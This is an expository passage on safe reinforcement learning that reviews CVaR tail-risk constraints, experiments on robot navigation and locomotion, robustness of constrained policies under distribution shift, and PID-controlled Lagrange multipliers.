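Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods that constrain mean cost on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and compared the average cost of the ten worst episodes with the limit of 25. PPO, SAC and the trust-region algorithm TRPO each used a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the constraint, while CPO and FOCOPS, another policy-optimisation method, enforced it in other ways.

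| Task | Method | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR | CVaR ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
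| PointGoal2 | SAC | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

None of the methods met the tail limit, but an ordinary test of mean cost would have caught eight of the nine failures in the table. Only CPO had a mean cost within the limit and a tail cost above it, and its return was about a ninth of the highest return.

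A later test on PointPush1, another navigation task, shows more clearly how the mean can hide a heavy tail. Tetteh and Fleming's own method had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204. Allowing for rounding, that is the highest CVaR possible with this mean, so almost all the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

### Four families of stricter constraints

Next, the researchers tried to bring the tail within the limit without losing the return. They tested four approaches:

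- **Feasibility gating** used a critic to predict whether the robot could avoid a violation. In one version, the policy pursued reward where the critic predicted that it could, and concentrated on reducing the danger elsewhere.
- **Budget as state** followed Sauté RL. The policy could see how much of its cost budget remained, and received a penalty instead of the task reward after overspending.
- **A tail-driven multiplier** responded to the ten most recent training episodes, using either their CVaR or their mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The critic still predicted only mean cost.
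- **A quantile critic** predicted 32 quantiles of future cost for each state and action, and the policy's penalty depended on the highest ones. The multiplier again used the CVaR of recent episodes.

On PointGoal1, all four approaches failed in the same way. As the penalty for cost increased, return fell towards zero, but CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. The researchers repeated the last two on PointButton1, where return stayed near zero and CVaR was between 200 and 420.

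The small samples may have contributed to the failure of the tail-driven multiplier. With ten recent episodes and α = 0.1, the CVaR is the cost of the worst episode, so the multiplier depends heavily on chance. But small samples can't explain why all four approaches failed. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may be in places the robot has to visit to do its task.

The study includes 38 training runs, each with a single seed, so the evidence covers many different settings but doesn't show how reliable any one of them is. For PointGoal1, the researchers used the full test to compare 17 policies, including one trained without a constraint.

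### Safe tails in locomotion

The researchers then tested OQ-SAC, a method adapted from ORAC that combines optimistic exploration with quantile critics. It trains more often on the steps with the highest costs and holds the multiplier fixed for each task. They compared it with SAC and PPO, again with Lagrange multipliers, on four locomotion tasks with speed limits. Each cell shows the average return, then the average CVaR. An asterisk means the policy from every seed met the limit.

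| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0* | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0* | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9* | 2,909 / 6.1* | 171 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8* | 551 / 54 |

OQ-SAC was safe on every seed in three of the four tasks. In Walker2d, it was run on five seeds instead of three, and one exceeded the limit with a CVaR of 28.3. PPO's results in Hopper and Ant show why each seed needs its own test. Its average CVaR was below 25 in both tasks, but at least one seed in each was unsafe.

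None of the three methods met the tail limit in any of four navigation tasks. Their average CVaRs ranged from 76 to 475, and no average return was above 8.

The researchers then removed parts of OQ-SAC to see which ones mattered. One version replaced the CVaR penalty with a penalty on mean cost, and another removed the optimistic exploration. Both were safe on every seed in HalfCheetah and Hopper. In Hopper, they also earned higher returns (1,246 and 1,162) than the full method. Neither part was necessary for a safe tail in these tasks, but the researchers didn't test a version without both.

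A stricter limit on the mean also worked in some cases. With a training limit of 5 or 10 instead of 25, SAC produced a policy with a safe tail in both HalfCheetah and Hopper. PPO managed this only in Hopper. These comparisons used one seed, and the researchers reported the setting with the highest return among those that passed the tail test. A setting chosen this way needs another test on new episodes.

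They also tested a version of WCSAC. It was safe on every seed in HalfCheetah and Ant, but in Ant its return was −683. In Walker2d and Hopper, its average CVaRs were 34.3 and 179.8. This version used a fixed multiplier of 5, compared with 20 to 30 for OQ-SAC, so the difference may not come from the critics alone.

The fixed multipliers were a response to a failed run in Ant. With a multiplier that reacted to costs, the return during training was 2,715 after 688,000 steps, but the final policy's return was −628. Its CVaR was 6.1, so it met the tail limit while failing at the task. Tetteh and Fleming describe the update as unstable in this comparison, but they don't claim that fixed multipliers are generally better, and a single seed is too little evidence for that.

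### Why locomotion was easier

Tetteh and Fleming argue that a policy can control the tail without losing return only if it often produces episodes that are both safe and high in return. In 200 further episodes per task, OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in all HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes. These safe episodes had median returns of 2,931 and 2,962, respectively. In PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. In PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but they made up only 7% of the total.

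This partly restates the result. If the ten worst of 100 episodes have an average cost of 25 or less, at least 91 episodes must be within the limit. Every policy that meets the tail limit therefore has frequent safe episodes, whatever made the task easy or hard.

To look for a cause, the researchers varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 but kept the training seed and the multiplier the same:

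| Hazards | Return | Episodes within the limit | Return in those episodes | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

With one hazard, 90% of the episodes were safe and had a high return, but the other 10% put the CVaR above the limit. The tail generally became worse with more hazards, but the two-hazard policy failed to learn the task and had a higher CVaR than the four-hazard policy. Because the multiplier stayed at 0.06, the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger penalty would have made the one-hazard policy safe.

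The main comparison can't establish the cause either. The tail was safe in every locomotion task and in no navigation task, but these groups differ in their robots, rewards and what the policy observes, as well as in how costs arise. Most results also come from only three seeds, with ten tail episodes per estimate. That is enough to show that CVaRs of several hundred exceed the limit, but it is weak evidence that a method will reliably stay below it.

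### Extending the test to shifted conditions

Passing a test shows only that a policy meets its limit under the tested conditions. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used eight methods to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals in a diabetes simulator. They trained each policy on one simulated patient, then tested it on nine others. The targets were to keep blood glucose in a healthy range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk score below 5. On average, seven of the eight methods met both targets on the training patient and missed both on the new patients. The eighth missed both targets on the training patient as well as the new ones.

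These measures were averages, so a test of the tail could give a worse result. Kwon and colleagues also lengthened the episodes from one day in training to seven in evaluation. Testing both groups of patients over episodes of the same length would separate the effect of a new patient from that of a longer episode.

A shift test should change one factor at a time. In the wet-floor example, the designer could lower the friction in small steps while keeping the layouts, sensors and costs the same. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) varies one physical parameter in this way, over a range with the training value in the middle. But it runs only ten episodes at each value, so the tail at α = 0.1 contains just one episode.

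Results are easier to compare if every friction level uses the same set of random starting conditions. Tetteh and Fleming similarly gave every policy the same numbered evaluation seeds. The designer can then record the lowest friction down to which the whole CVaR interval stays within the limit, and the first lower level at which the whole interval is above it. The policy starts to exceed the limit somewhere between these two levels, and running more episodes there narrows the gap.

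Combined shifts need their own tests, because a robot may cope with a wet floor or a heavy load but not both together. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, has 44 settings for isolated shifts and a separate evaluation that includes combined ones. Some of its plots compare the safety success rate with performance, which shows when a policy stays safe by doing less of its task.

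The designer should fix the test shifts before training. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), another benchmark, warns that the choice of disturbance settings can significantly affect how algorithms compare. Some methods also train on a range of conditions. In *Optimal Transport Perturbations*, one comparison method trained on the middle half of the test range, while another trained on variations in a parameter other than the one tested. Only the second method's results show how well such training works under a kind of change that was absent from it.

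Choosing between policies requires the same care. Suppose ten policies each have a cost of 100 in 4% of episodes under a test shift, so their true CVaR is 40. In a test of 100 episodes, each has a 23% chance of producing at most two bad episodes and so appearing to meet the limit of 25. There is a 93% chance that at least one policy passes. If the designer picks a policy that passed and runs 100 new episodes, the second test has a 77% chance of revealing the mistake.

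## Preparing a policy for a shift before deployment

If a policy fails a shift test, the designer can retrain it for that shift. The designer can set a stricter tail limit in the original environment, or train against an uncertainty set, a collection of changed environments the policy might meet. Both approaches plan for the worst change within some bound, and CVaR is already a worst case of this kind.

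### CVaR as a worst-case mean

Suppose an opponent can change the probabilities of 100 recorded episodes, each initially 1%, to make the mean cost as high as possible. The opponent can make each episode at most 1/α times as likely as before, so at α = 0.1 the limit is 10% per episode. The opponent therefore gives 10% to each of the ten costliest episodes and nothing to the rest. The mean cost is then the average of the ten highest costs, which is the CVaR.

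In general:

CVaR(Z) = maximum over ξ of E[ξZ], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

The weight ξ is a density ratio, the factor by which the opponent multiplies each outcome's probability. In the dual form of CVaR, the CVaR of Z is the largest mean E[ξZ] the opponent can reach with weights that average 1 and never exceed 1/α. This follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Because the weights average 1, E[ξZ] equals ν + E[ξ(Z − ν)] for any threshold ν. Because no weight exceeds 1/α, this is at most ν + E[(Z − ν)⁺]/α, which equals the CVaR when ν is the VaR. The opponent reaches this bound with weights of 1/α above the VaR, 0 below it, and whatever value at the VaR makes the average 1.

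If a policy has a cost of 100 in 2% of episodes and no cost otherwise, the opponent at α = 0.1 can raise the 2% to 20%. The mean cost then becomes 20, which equals the policy's original CVaR. More generally, a policy with a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.1 has a mean cost of at most 25 under any shift that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely.

### One budget for the whole episode

The outcomes in the dual form are whole episodes, but many shifts change single transitions, such as the chance of slipping on the next step. In 2015, Chow, Tamar and colleagues extended the result to these changes. In their theorem, the opponent multiplies the probability of each transition by a factor δ, with a limit on the product along every possible episode:

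δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α

The highest mean total cost the opponent can reach is then the CVaR at α. This is because an episode's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so the product of the factors is the episode's density ratio, which has the same limit as in the dual form.

All the steps share one budget, which is 10 at α = 0.1. If the first transition becomes five times as likely, the later ones can together contribute at most another factor of two. Many robust methods instead allow the worst change at every step. Even a factor of 1.1 per step can then make a 50-step episode 117 times as likely.

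The theorem needs a correction because each factor, as printed, depends only on the current and next states, while the worst reweighting may also depend on earlier steps. Suppose a fair coin is tossed three times and each head costs 1. At α = 0.5, the worst four of the eight sequences have one total of 3 and three totals of 2, so the CVaR is 2.25. To reach this value, the opponent must leave the third toss fair after two heads but force a head after a tail and then a head. An opponent who sees only the latest toss can't distinguish these cases. The CVaR is still an upper bound on the mean cost such an opponent can cause, so the guarantee for the policy still holds. The CVaR equals the highest such mean if the state includes the accumulated cost.

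Chow, Tamar and colleagues also tested policies on maps that differed from the training map. They trained the policies to cross a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles, where each move cost 1 and hitting an obstacle cost 40. For the test, they gave each obstacle a 50% chance of moving to a neighbouring cell. In 400 runs on 20 changed maps, a policy trained for the lowest mean cost failed more than 120 times, and a policy trained for CVaR at α = 0.11 failed 5 times. Among successful runs, the CVaR policy's mean cost was about 4% higher (18.9 against 18.1).

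The theorem doesn't fully explain this result, because a moved obstacle causes crashes in a cell that was always free in training. The safer policy took slightly longer routes, which probably left more room around the obstacles.

### How much worse the tail can become

The 2015 theorem bounds only the mean cost after a shift. Keeping the tail within the limit after the shift requires a stronger guarantee.

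If the shift makes no outcome more than k times as likely as in training, the CVaR at tail fraction α after the shift can't exceed the training CVaR at tail fraction α/k. By the dual form, the CVaR after the shift is the worst mean over all reweightings that make no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it was after the shift. Combined with the shift, any such reweighting makes no outcome more than k/α times as likely as in training, and the training CVaR at α/k is the worst mean over all reweightings within that limit.

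Some shift also reaches this bound. If the worst α/k share of training episodes becomes k times as common, those episodes fill the whole of the new worst α share. Therefore:

worst CVaR at α after the shift = training CVaR at α/k

For the policy with failures in 2% of episodes, α = 0.1 and a limit of 25, this gives:

| Failures become at most | Share of episodes | Worst mean | Worst CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
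| as common as in training | 2% | 2 | 20 |
| 1.25 times as common | 2.5% | 2.5 | 25 |
| 2 times as common | 4% | 4 | 40 |
| 5 times as common | 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 10 times as common | 20% | 20 | 100 |

The mean stays within 20 even when failures become ten times as common, as the theorem guarantees, but the tail risk exceeds its limit once they become more than 1.25 times as common.

The formula also gives a training target. To keep CVaR within 25 after failures double, the policy must have a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.05 in training, so it can fail in at most 1.25% of episodes. For a tenfold increase, it can fail in at most 0.25%. Lower failure rates also take more test episodes to verify. If the policy never fails in the test, about 120 episodes are enough to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 2.5%, but showing that it is below 0.25% takes about 1,200.

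### Finding k, and when no k exists

The value of k is easiest to justify when only the starting situations change. Suppose 10% of a delivery robot's training episodes took place in crowded corridors, and the hospital expects 30% after deployment. Crowded episodes become three times as common and the others rarer. If the robot's behaviour within each kind of corridor stays the same, no outcome becomes more than three times as likely, so k = 3. The designer should then apply the limit at α = 0.033.

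Changes in the dynamics are harder to bound, because small changes at each step multiply over the episode. A designer could instead estimate how much more common each level of episode cost becomes. This estimate is enough for the formula, since CVaR depends only on the distribution of costs, but making it usually requires data from the new conditions.

The formula doesn't protect against outcomes that were impossible in training, because their density ratio is infinite. Suppose the floor at the new site has a staircase, and the robot falls down it in 1% of episodes at a cost of 500. The falls alone add 50 to the CVaR at α = 0.1. Training at a smaller α doesn't help, because none of the reweighted episodes contains a fall.

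In principle, the formula covers a failure that was possible in training but did not occur in the recorded episodes. However, the CVaR at α/k estimated from those episodes will be too low.

### Robust CVaR with a limit at each step

Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study the worst CVaR over an uncertainty set. In the simplest version, the probability of each transition can rise to at most K times its training value. They conclude that minimising the worst CVaR at level α is then equivalent to minimising CVaR at level α/K in the original environment.

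This is the formula from above, but that formula requires a limit on the density ratio of the whole episode, while theirs limits the ratio for each transition. Suppose a robot makes two moves and slips on each with a probability of 10%. Slipping twice costs 100 and anything else costs nothing, so 1% of episodes cost 100. With K = 2, the chance of each slip can rise to 20%, which raises the chance of slipping twice to 4%. At α = 0.1, the worst-case CVaR is then 40. The formula with α/K = 0.05 gives only 20, so the policy would wrongly pass a limit of 25. Here α should be divided by K² = 4, because each of the two slips can become twice as likely.

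Ni and Lai also consider a limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the average difference between two distributions. Some transitions can then become many times as likely, as long as the average difference stays small. This limit leads to another risk measure, entropic value-at-risk. This approach doesn't cover originally impossible outcomes either, because giving them any probability makes the KL divergence infinite.

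In a third version, the limit K varies with the state and action. For example, a designer could allow no change on dry carpet and a doubling on tiles that may be wet. Ni and Lai define a risk measure for this case, NCVaR, and give an algorithm to minimise it. With a limit of 1 everywhere, the algorithm is the same as the 2015 dynamic-programming method that Hau and colleagues later proved to be wrong in general.

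The experiments used the grid with 80 obstacles. With α = 0.48 and K = 2, Ni and Lai trained for CVaR at 0.24 and found that the path became longer. They show maps of the values and paths, but don't report how often the policies fail when the environment changes.

### CPPO and the value function range

A designer may not know how the environment will change, or whether the sensors will go wrong instead. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) looked for a property of the policy that limits the damage in either case.

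They start from the value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state. The value function range (VFR) is the gap between its highest and lowest values. If all states have similar values, ending up in an unexpected state makes little difference. For a change in the dynamics, they prove that:

change in mean return ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) × D × VFR

Here γ is the discount factor, and D is the largest total variation distance between the old and new next-state distributions, which is the most that the shift can change the probability of any set of next states.

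When the observation is disturbed, the environment behaves as before, but the policy acts as if the environment were in another state. The bound has a similar form, with D now measuring the change in the policy's action probabilities. It also has a second term that depends on the size of the rewards and doesn't shrink with the VFR.

Both bounds are loose. With γ = 0.99, D = 0.01 and VFR = 50, the bound for changed dynamics is 99. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted return cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out almost nothing, but it is useful for showing what to reduce.

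The VFR is hard to estimate, and raising the value of the single worst state could make the policy too pessimistic. Ying and colleagues therefore replace the worst state's value with a tail average over the starting states. They then replace that with the average return of the worst episodes, which is never higher and is easier to measure. Their algorithm, CPPO, maximises the mean return while keeping the average return of the worst episodes above a limit. It uses a threshold and a Lagrange multiplier, as Chow and Ghavamzadeh do, and updates the policy with PPO.

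These replacements weaken the link with the theory. A good average over the worst episodes doesn't rule out a very low value in a state that the policy rarely visits during training, so the VFR can still be large.

CPPO's limit also changes during training. It is set to the previous round's average return over a larger share of the worst episodes than the constraint covers. For example, the worst 10% of episodes might have to average as high a return as the worst 20% did last time. This pushes the policy to keep improving, but in this example a policy that has stopped improving will still miss the limit unless its worst 20% of returns are all equal. A designer who needs a specific safety limit would have to set it separately.

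### What the CPPO tests measured

The tests used simulated robots, with ten training seeds per method. For tests without disturbance, the table gives the average return and standard deviation of PPO, CPPO and a neural-network version of Chow and Ghavamzadeh's algorithm.

| Task | PPO | CPPO | Chow and Ghavamzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,372 ± 301 | 3,515 ± 247 | 7 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,245 ± 947 | 3,681 ± 1,121 | 929 ± 563 |
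| Walker2d | 2,946 ± 944 | 3,194 ± 648 | 597 ± 220 |
| Swimmer | 122 ± 8 | 183 ± 46 | 55 ± 19 |
| Hopper | 2,726 ± 886 | 3,145 ± 158 | 1,039 ± 21 |

CPPO had the highest average in every task, though most of its advantage over PPO is small compared with the variation between seeds.

Ying and colleagues then changed the mass of four of the robots and, in separate tests, added random noise to the policies' observations. Returns fell as the mass moved further above or below its training value, and as the noise increased. CPPO generally kept a higher return than the other methods, most clearly in Swimmer and Hopper. It also did well in these tasks without a disturbance, so its higher returns don't by themselves prove that the disturbances reduced its performance less.

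The disturbances barely affected the version of Chow and Ghavamzadeh's algorithm. Ying and colleagues explain that its VFR was small because it earned little from any state. A small VFR is therefore useful only if the policy also earns a good return.

All these results are average returns, so they don't show whether the worst episodes stayed within a limit after the mass changed. CPPO often exceeded its cost limit in Tangri and Calliess's tests even without a shift.

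### Robust constrained decision problems

A robust CMDP combines a separate cost limit, d, with an uncertainty set. The task is to find the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those whose worst-case cost stays within d. The environment that is worst for reward may differ from the one that is worst for cost.

Most methods assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. This assumption makes it possible to calculate a policy step by step, and the problem is generally intractable without it. However, it also allows combinations that would never occur. For example, a wet floor may be slippery everywhere, but a rectangular set can include one that is slippery only where the robot needs to brake.

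The three methods below limit the mean cost in each environment. Rigter explains that this protects against uncertainty about the environment but is neutral towards chance within it, which makes sense if the policy will run many times and good and bad runs can average out. Limiting the mean isn't enough to limit tail risk, because the CVaR can exceed d even when the mean stays within d in every environment.

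### R3C: training on a few chosen environments

Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, use a small set that the designer picks by hand. For a robot balancing a pole, it might contain three pole lengths. Their method, Robust Return Robust Constraint (R3C), works as follows:

1. The policy acts in the normal simulator.
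2. At each step, the changed simulators calculate where the same action would have led.
3. One critic uses the next state with the lowest predicted return, and another uses the next state with the highest predicted cost.
4. The Lagrange multiplier responds to the worst-case cost estimate.

A milder version, RC, uses the worst case only for the cost. A soft-robust version averages the return over the environments but still uses the worst case for the cost.

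The researchers tested these versions on six tasks with five seeds each, using two standard training algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. They evaluated each policy in nine or ten changed environments not used in training. The overshoot is how far the average cost exceeded the limit, or zero when it did not. The maximum return is 1,000.

| Version | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
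|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constraint | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| RC | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| R3C | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |
| Soft-robust | 723 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |

R3C nearly halved the overshoot and had the highest returns, but its policies still exceeded the limit. In the tasks that the paper describes in detail, the limit was 0.1 or 0.115, so the average overshoot was about as large as the limit.

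The theory doesn't guarantee a better result. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the critics' calculation converges for a fixed policy, but they don't prove that training produces a policy within the limit. The changed simulators supply only single next states, so the policy never completes an episode in them. This can keep the multiplier above zero even after the policy meets the limit in the normal simulator.

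The test environments varied the same physical property as the training environments, such as the pole's length. The results therefore show how well the policies coped with new values of that property, and don't extend to other kinds of change.

### RCPO: bounding each update

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) identifies another weakness of R3C. When the policy changes, its worst-case environment can change too, so an update that assumes the old worst case may make the policy perform worse in the new one.

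Their method is called Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO). It is different from the RCPO that He and colleagues tested in the navigation scenarios, which has no uncertainty set. The uncertainty set covers a range of transition probabilities around a reference model, for instance all those within a given KL divergence. Each round has two parts:

- The algorithm searches the set for the environment with the lowest reward under the current policy. It then improves the reward in that environment, while keeping the new policy close to the current one.
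- It searches for the environment that is worst for the constraint, and moves the new policy by the smallest amount that brings it back within the limit there, according to a local estimate.

Sun and colleagues prove bounds on how far one update can reduce the worst-case reward or break the worst-case constraint. Both bounds tighten as the maximum change to the policy gets smaller, and the constraint bound also includes the error in finding the worst environment. The bounds loosen if the current policy already breaks the constraint.

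In practice, the bounds are far too large to certify a policy. For a task with four actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum policy change of 0.001, the bound allows a violation of more than 100,000, although the constrained total in this setting can never exceed 100. The theorem supports small updates, but a designer would still need to test the policy.

The tests included three small problems with five runs each. RCPO met the limit in all of them. PCPO, a similar method without an uncertainty set, broke the limit in a gambling problem and a frozen-lake problem, but met it in the third, where the constraint was easy to meet. In the gambling problem, RCPO's reward was close to that of an unconstrained robust method. With neural networks and random noise in the environment, RCPO got much more reward than CPO and PCPO in a task where a robot gathers objects. The paper plots average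 performance, which doesn't show the worst outcomes.

### When the multiplier has no right value

Training with a Lagrange multiplier relies on some value of λ leading to the best policy within the limit. An ordinary CMDP with a mean constraint has zero duality gap, which supports this approach. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that a robust CMDP can have a positive gap, using a counterexample with only two states, two actions and one uncertain transition probability.

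A simplified example shows how a gap affects training. Suppose that a designer has three policies with the following worst-case rewards and costs, and a limit of 25:

| Policy | Reward | Cost | L at λ = 0.1 | L at λ = 0.16 | L at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 7.5 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

C is the best policy that meets the limit, but at every λ, either A or B has a higher L. The maximum L over the policies is lowest at λ = 0.16, where it equals 6. The best reward within the limit is 5, so the duality gap is 1.

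A multiplier λ that responds to violations can make training alternate between two policies, A and B. Policy A breaks the limit, so λ rises until training favors B. Since B is below the limit, λ then falls until training favors A again. The final policy may be unsafe or needlessly cautious, depending on when training stops.

An ordinary CMDP avoids this problem because A and B can be mixed. Choosing between them with a fair coin before each episode gives an average reward of 6 and an average cost of 25. A single policy that randomizes its actions at each step can match these averages. With an uncertainty set, however, a single policy that matches the mixture in one environment may not match it in another, so its worst case can be worse than the mixture's. Tossing the coin before each episode would still work if a designer is willing to deploy a system that follows A half the time.

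Whether a gap exists therefore depends on which policies are allowed. Ma and colleagues mention another proof, which shows no gap for a different class of policies. They also stress that a primal-dual method may still find the best policy despite a gap. But the gap removes the usual reason for expecting the method to succeed, which matters for R3C because R3C updates a multiplier in this way.

Their own method, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), doesn't use a multiplier. It builds on CRPO, a 2021 method that updates the policy to raise the reward when the policy meets its limits and to reduce any violation when it doesn't. In the example, such a method could settle on C because it doesn't combine reward and cost into one score.

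Ma and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, RRPO converges to an approximately optimal policy that meets the worst-case limits. If the uncertainty set is small enough, the number of rounds it needs matches the best known lower bound for the problem without uncertainty. The proof assumes that the algorithm can calculate the worst-case values, which is easier for some uncertainty sets than others. In a small grid world and a task where a car climbs a hill, RRPO stayed safe under changed dynamics, whereas CRPO could break the worst-case limit.

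### Does robustness make a policy too cautious?

Rigter's main objection to robust methods is that they can give up performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in a highly unlikely one. Mankowitz and colleagues found signs of this in their own walking task with changed thigh lengths. The robust policies' costs were far below the limit, which suggests that the policies could have earned more reward.

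Still, robust training doesn't always reduce reward. In the changed environments, R3C earned 61 points more than the ordinary method with D4PG and 154 more with DMPO, although the first difference is within the variation between runs. The policies without robust training had adapted closely to the environment as it was before the change. R3C might not earn more in an unchanged environment.

Averaging over the environments is less cautious than using the worst one. Mankowitz and colleagues found that their soft-robust version was competitive with R3C but performed worse when the changes became large. Averaging can also hide a violation of a tail limit in one environment. Suppose a robot trains equally on three floors and fails in 1%, 2% and 4% of episodes, with a cost of 100 per failure. Overall, the failure rate is 2.3% and the CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 23, which meets a limit of 25. On the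 most slippery floor, where the robot fails in 4% of episodes, the CVaR is 40.

CVaR is a compromise because it averages over many bad outcomes instead of using only the worst. The shared budget in the 2015 theorem is also less extreme than assuming the worst case at every step. But a designer who wants to keep tail risk at level α low after a shift has to train with CVaR at level α/k, which approaches the worst possible cost as k grows. At α = 0.1, preparing for a hundredfold increase (k = 100) means training on the worst 0.1% of episodes.

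Designers can therefore best avoid excess caution by finding evidence about which changes are likely. If records show that the floor is wet on one day in five, the designer can set k or choose the test floors to match, rather than making the policy cautious enough for much larger changes. If a shift falls outside the chosen set, the guarantee no longer holds, and the system has to detect the change and adapt while running.

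## Updating the multiplier while the environment changes

A Lagrange multiplier rises when a policy exceeds its limit, so one way to handle a shift is to keep updating the multiplier and the policy after deployment. The updates need a constant step size because, with shrinking steps, they would respond more slowly the longer the system ran. Even with constant steps, the multiplier tends to react late and then overshoot.

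### The multiplier as a feedback controller

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts an input to close the gap, as a thermostat does with temperature. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe constrained training in these terms. The measured quantity is the policy's mean episode cost, the target is the limit d, and the input is λ. The usual update is:

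λ ← max(0, λ + K_I × (cost − d))

Here K_I is the step size. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus K_I times the sum of all violations so far, with slack counted as negative. Engineers call this integral control.

Suppose a robot with a cost limit of 25 moves onto a wet floor, where its current policy has a mean cost of 65. If training ran to completion at a fixed λ, the cost would settle at 65 − 10λ, so meeting the limit requires λ = 4. In each round, the algorithm measures the cost, updates λ, and trains just long enough to move the cost halfway to 65 − 10λ. The table starts with λ at zero and uses K_I = 0.1. The last two columns add a proportional term, explained below.

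| Round | Cost, integral only | λ, integral only | Cost, with proportional term | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 4 | 65 | 6 |
| 2 | 45 | 6 | 35 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 6 | 22.5 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 20.6 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 | 22.3 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 20 | 3.5 | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 25 | 3.5 | 25.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 27.5 | 3.75 | 25.2 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 27.5 | 4 | 25.2 | 4.0 |

With integral control alone, λ reaches the correct value in the first round but keeps rising, because the policy hasn't adjusted yet and the cost is still above the limit of 25. By round 3 the cost is exactly at the limit, but λ is 6, so training lowers the cost to 15 and sacrifices reward unnecessarily. Because the cost is now under the limit, λ falls below 4, and in round 8 the policy exceeds the limit again. The cycle takes eight rounds, and λ lags the cost by two rounds, or a quarter of a cycle. Stooke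 and colleagues saw the same quarter-cycle lag in real training runs.

### Proportional and derivative terms

Their remedy is a PID controller, a standard design in engineering whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P × (cost − d) + K_I × S + K_D × (rise in cost since the last round))

S is the running sum of violations, which also cannot fall below zero. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary multiplier.

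The proportional term responds to the current violation. In the table, K_P is 0.05, which adds 2 to λ in the first round and brings the cost down faster. Once the cost drops below 25, the term turns negative and lowers λ sooner than the integral term would. The cost then falls only to 20.6 instead of 15, and the later violation almost disappears. The integral term is still necessary because the wet floor requires λ to stay at 4, and the proportional term is zero when the cost is at the limit.

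The derivative term can raise λ before the cost exceeds its limit. Suppose the cost rises from 10 to 20 in one round, with S at zero and K_D = 0.3. The proportional term is −0.25 and the derivative term is 3, so λ becomes 2.75 while the cost is still 5 below the limit. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, so it never works against a decrease.

Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO and tested it on simulated robots in Safety Gym. With an ordinary multiplier, costs oscillated or overshot the limit in most environments. In a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, a proportional term removed the oscillations at cost limits from 50 to 200, and a derivative term removed the initial overshoot. A much larger integral gain K_I also stopped the oscillations, but the multiplier λ then swung between extremes and the policy earned less reward. Across four environments,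 the proportional term reduced total violation during training for every K_I below 0.1.

The environments stayed the same throughout the experiments, so the controller was responding to changes in the policy as the policy learned. We can reasonably infer how the controller would respond to a change in the environment, such as a wet floor, but these experiments don't test it.

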